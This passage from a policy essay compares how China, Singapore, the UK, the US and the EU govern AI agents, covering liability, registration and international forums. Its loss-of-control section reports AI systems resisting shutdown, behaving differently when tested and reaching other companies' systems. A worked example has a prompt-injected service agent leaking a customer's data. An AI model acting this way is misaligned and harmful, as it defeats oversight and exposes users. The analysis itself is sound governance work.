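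An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for any single event or by limiting how many of its customers rely on one model. Both limits leave part of the largest losses uninsured. After September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to share the biggest losses with them. A similar arrangement for AI would keep insurance available, but taxpayers would carry part of a risk that developers and their customers created.

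## Where the governance agendas agree and disagree

The table compares how five legal systems answer the four questions about agents. "Law" means binding rules, "guidance" means official advice or policy without penalties of its own, and "unsettled" means nobody has given a firm answer.

| | Who may let an agent act? | Who is responsible? | How to protect it? | Who pays and profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
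| China | Guidance: the user, within three classes of decision | Law: usually whoever was at fault | Guidance: testing and filing in sensitive sectors | Guidance: a national adoption target |
| Singapore | Guidance: the deployer sets limits and approval points | Guidance: named people at each company | Guidance: least privilege, testing and logs | Unsettled: companies divide costs by contract |
| UK | Unsettled: whether an agent can give its user's consent | Law: the business that uses the agent | Guidance: the six agencies' advice | Guidance: services disclose links with sellers |
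| US | Unsettled: the user's permission may be enough | Law: mostly negligence and contract | Guidance: NIST and the six agencies | Unsettled: who pays for a purchase outside the mandate |
| EU | Law: duties depend on the agent's purpose | Law: the manufacturer, for defects that harm consumers | Law: security duties for high-risk agents from December 2027 | Law: banks refund unauthorized payments |

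A cell marked "guidance" can still have law behind it, such as data protection law in Singapore.

### Common ground

All five systems leave responsibility with people and companies. They also favor limiting what an agent can access and keeping records of what it did. These three principles are easy to accept, partly because companies want limits and logs for their own security and partly because none of the principles determines who pays for an accident.

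Researchers have reached similar conclusions. In May 2026 Singapore hosted more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The result was Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). At a UN session in July, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, described its ten principles for agents. It said that workable tools already exist for some of them, such as least privilege and traceable identity, but that governing many agents together is still a research problem. Its remarks appear in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session.

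Different sets of rules can use the same word but require different things. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys told the session that his company had trouble with terms such as "transparency" when it tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules. In an international standard, the term meant that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant that a company must have evidence such as system logs. A company could do one without the other. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that the same model can be "high-risk" in one country and lightly regulated in another, while a third country may require its developer to file documents with the state.

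### New rules or existing law

British regulators and the chairman of the American FTC want to apply existing law first. That law already makes businesses responsible for the tools they use, and a new statute's definition of an agent could soon be outdated. China and Singapore have each written a document specifically about agents, because a system that acts over many steps raises problems that a chatbot doesn't. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because neither document is a statute.

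The Commission has said that the AI Act covers agents, but Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU and its member states see questions of accountability, oversight and control that existing frameworks don't yet adequately address. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, calls agentic AI "a governance step change". It argues that institutions designed to oversee static models don't fit systems that can cause harm without an identifiable human in the loop.

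Other proposals fall in between. At India's AI summit in February, Ellie Sakhaee of Google's public policy team suggested regulating the applications of agents rather than the underlying models, according to Digital Watch's record of the session, *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). This would suit Google, which develops models. Concordia AI wants safety standards that get stricter as agents become more autonomous, and compares them to the levels used for self-driving cars.

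Existing law works well when a shop's agent refuses a valid refund, because the shop owes the refund no matter who or what refused it. It works less well when an agent ticks a consent box that its user never saw. This difference is a reason to add rules for particular gaps rather than write one general law on agents.

### Who draws the line between human and agent decisions

Governments disagree mainly about the state's role in high-stakes decisions. China and the EU give the state a large role in sensitive areas. Chinese regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and EU legislators have listed the uses that require human oversight. For ordinary office work, both mostly let companies decide what agents may do on their own, as Singapore, Britain and the United States do more generally.

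The argument for state involvement is that a company may count only its own losses. The shoe shop's spending limit, for example, caught overpaid refunds but not wrongly refused ones. Brazil told the United Nations session that humans must keep final control over decisions that AI supports, especially those that affect people's rights, jobs, credit or public services. Lithuania wants human oversight, validation or intervention at critical decision points.

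The argument for letting the company set the limits is that it knows the task and can adjust them as agents improve. Sakhaee expects people to move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and eventually to more distant command. Austin Mayron, acting director of the US center for AI standards (CAISI), took a similar view of standards at the same summit. He wanted industry to identify the problems holding back adoption before the government helped solve them.

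The UN panel's findings complicate both arguments, because a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. The panel would assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgment, and to tasks that nobody can yet check automatically. A hospital knows better than a ministry which of its tasks are uncertain, but patients also have a stake in the ethical judgments. This is a reason for the state to reserve some decisions for people and let the hospital decide where else to require human approval.

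### Whether the developer or the deployer carries the loss

In Britain, a customer can hold a business responsible for the agent it used. The EU's new product liability rules let consumers claim from the manufacturer, while in American and Chinese law, liability usually depends on who was careless. Customers can identify the business that used the agent more easily than the developer, but the developer is better placed to improve the agent.

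The United Nations panel says liability frameworks need to account for attribution and operational control. The company in control can differ from one accident to another. In the PocketOS case, the developer had trained the model, but the cloud provider controlled how quickly a deletion took effect.

The choice between developer and deployer liability also affects countries differently. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the panel, and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones. Pakistan's delegate raised this problem at the UN session, saying that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess". If the deployer is liable, a shop in Nairobi could have to pay for a fault in a foreign model that neither it nor Kenya's regulators could inspect. Countries that import agents therefore have a reason to prefer developer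 liability, which exporting countries have a reason to resist.

### Whether to register agents

China is exploring platforms that would register agents and their developers. The United States is working on voluntary identity standards instead. The EU will require developers to register most high-risk AI systems, but it has no general register of agents.

Smaller countries are interested too. Estonia is developing identity and registry frameworks and a public-sector pilot so that the state can deal with agents safely. The Costa Rican co-chair of the UN session described this work and listed what agents will need across borders, including verifiable identity, traceable delegation, permissions that software can read and effective revocation.

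A tax office has good reason to want all this. If an agent files a return, the office needs to know whose return it is and whether the taxpayer has since withdrawn the agent's permission. The privacy objection to a universal register is weak here because the office already knows who the taxpayer is.

### Loss of control or everyday misuse

Experts disagree about which dangers to prioritize. Some worry most about loss of control, in which an agent pursues a goal in ways that people can't correct or stop. Others put fraud, data leaks and manipulation first, which can happen without any loss of control.

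The UN panel puts loss of control first in its list of what changes with agents. It reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in actual use.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts believe limits on an agent's resources and permissions will prevent a loss of control. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 weaken that view, because agents had reached other companies' systems during tests.

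The everyday dangers are also well documented. The panel cites research in which attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. This worst case matters because an attacker needs only one agent that is easy to fool. The average for coding agents in Gray Swan's competition, which used different models and methods, was 2.5%.

The disagreement doesn't follow national lines neatly. The panel has two Chinese members, and its members say they broadly agree with the report, though not with every point. Concordia AI has also called for international red lines. The US government moved away from the safety agenda in 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Mayron said the change signaled a shift toward standards and innovation. But by autumn 2026, American agencies were publishing advice on incidents during the training of highly capable agents.

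The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific assessment, told the UN session that the most serious risks were no longer just speculation. But the writer added that broad effects on work, information and government may matter most and are the least understood.

Misuse and loss of control both call for limited access, logs and a way to stop an agent. Which danger a government puts first matters more for when safety has to be shown. A government that mainly fears misuse can let companies release agents and correct mistakes as they appear, which resembles China's approach to office agents. One that mainly fears loss of control needs convincing tests before release, because it may not be able to correct a mistake afterward. Such tests are hard to design if the agent can detect that it is being tested.

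### A data leak across three countries

Suppose a watch retailer in Singapore uses a customer service agent built by an American developer. The retailer has a German-language website with prices in euros. A criminal emails the agent hidden instructions, and it replies with the home address of Jonas, a customer in Leipzig, and a record of the €6,000 watch he bought. Assume the retailer was careless about security.

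The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods to people in the EU. The website is good evidence that this retailer does so. The table shows what authorities in the five systems could do.

| Authority | Whom it could act against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony's data protection authority | The retailer, and the developer if it handles the customers' data | Can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU |
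| Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission | The retailer, and possibly the developer if it handles the data | Fines go to the government |
| US Federal Trade Commission | The developer | Must show an unfair or deceptive practice |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Nobody, unless the leak also affects people in Britain | Has no role in Jonas's case |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Nobody, unless the case involves people or data processing in China | Has no role in Jonas's case |

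For the most serious breaches, the German authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. The GDPR also requires a retailer like this one to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the authority someone to contact but probably no money to seize. The Singapore commission is best placed to make the retailer fix the agent, because it can investigate and fine the retailer in its home country.

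The developer's duties under the GDPR depend on who hosts the agent. If the retailer runs it on its own servers, the developer has hardly any direct duties. If the developer hosts it and handles customers' data for the retailer, the developer must keep that data secure. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help Jonas, because they cover destroyed or corrupted data but not leaked data.

None of these fines would compensate Jonas, but he can sue the retailer in a German court under the GDPR. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a case about Facebook data that simply losing control of personal data can count as harm, and indicated that €100 could be appropriate compensation. But if the retailer has no assets in the EU, Jonas would need a court in Singapore to enforce the judgment. Singapore courts generally do that only if the defendant was present in the foreign country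 or accepted its court's jurisdiction, and shipping watches to Leipzig probably doesn't meet either condition.

Jonas could sue in Singapore instead, where the retailer has money. Singapore's data protection law lets individuals claim for loss or damage, which the Court of Appeal held in 2022 includes emotional distress but not the mere loss of control over data. Jonas's most straightforward claim therefore fails there, although it succeeds in the country where the retailer has no money. If he could prove real distress, he might win in Singapore, but a lawyer there would probably cost more than the award.

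An American lawsuit against the developer looks no more likely to succeed. Jonas can't sue under the statute the FTC enforces. California lets consumers claim fixed damages for some data breaches, but only if they are California residents. A negligence claim could fail because Jonas has suffered no injury or property damage. The FTC might act if the developer exaggerated the agent's security, since the FTC's powers cover some conduct in the United States that harms consumers abroad.

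Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned at the UN session that fragmented rules make it difficult to determine which law applies and who is responsible. In Jonas's case, both are fairly easy to determine because the retailer is responsible under both German and Singapore data protection law, but getting €100 from it is harder.

### What the UN can do

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Several speakers at the session on safe AI discussed agents, but agents aren't among the four areas of convergence listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary. Those areas are AI's promise, unequal access, human rights and international cooperation.

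The participants differ even on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay want AI grounded in human rights law, while a statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, doesn't mention human rights. According to the analysis, universal access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Progress on access would help countries that can't afford agents, but it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent causes harm.

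The UN's Scientific Panel is more specific about agents. It wants frameworks for liability, oversight and incident reporting to catch up, and sees a need for secure common protocols for communication and payments. Its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, but it could help with the dispute over dangers, because whether agents get around their limits is partly a question of fact. More experiments won't settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay, since that is mostly a question of fairness and incentives.

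### The OECD and China's new organization

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles don't mention agents by name, but they call for traceability and for ways to override or safely shut down a system that misbehaves. Company representatives at the Indian summit favored the OECD as the main international forum. They also preferred voluntary standards, and the OECD's principles aren't binding. China isn't a member, which limits what the OECD could settle between China and the United States, the two countries that build most leading models.

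The OECD also supports the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for AI developers that began in the G7. A Japanese adviser told the UN session that Japan had compared the code with Southeast Asia's framework for advanced models and found many more similarities than gaps. That result is encouraging, but Infosys's experience suggests that such comparisons get harder at the level of detail a company needs.

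China has helped create an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. WAICO doesn't appear to have taken a position on agents yet.

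Supporters see WAICO as a way to give developing countries more influence. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a Tsinghua University research center, highlights 5,000 training places for these countries. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue that the rise of agents has widened the gap facing developing countries, which already struggle to assess systems, audit their security and set standards. Xinhua reports that he sees open-source AI as part of the answer.

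Training could help a country judge the agents it imports, and WAICO could spread Chinese technical standards among its members. WAICO seems much less likely to bring the American and Chinese approaches together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

### How much the rules need to match

Other countries disagree on how much law they should share. Bangladesh called for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards. Australia wants to build on existing work and warned that a single approach won't suit everyone. Brazil wants systems to work together without limiting each state's right to write its own rules. Pakistan supports common standards but fears that a few states and companies will write them for everyone else.

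Costa Rica's proposal for "minimal viable interoperability" may be the easiest to accept. Costa Rica wants progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue on May 3–4, 2027. Countries could later recognize each other's tests and audits. If the Singapore retailer reported its leak in a common format, regulators elsewhere could quickly check whether other shops' agents had the same weakness. That would protect future customers, though Jonas would still have no compensation.

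A senior official from the EU's data protection supervisor wanted to go further and compared AI to aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Aviation also has a compensation treaty, the Montreal Convention of 1999, which makes airlines pay for passengers' injuries on international flights, up to a limit, even without proof that the airline was careless. Many victims can sue under it in the country where they live. A similar treaty for agents would let someone like Jonas sue at home and get a judgment that other countries would enforce. Governments would have to agree on whether the developer or the deployer pays.
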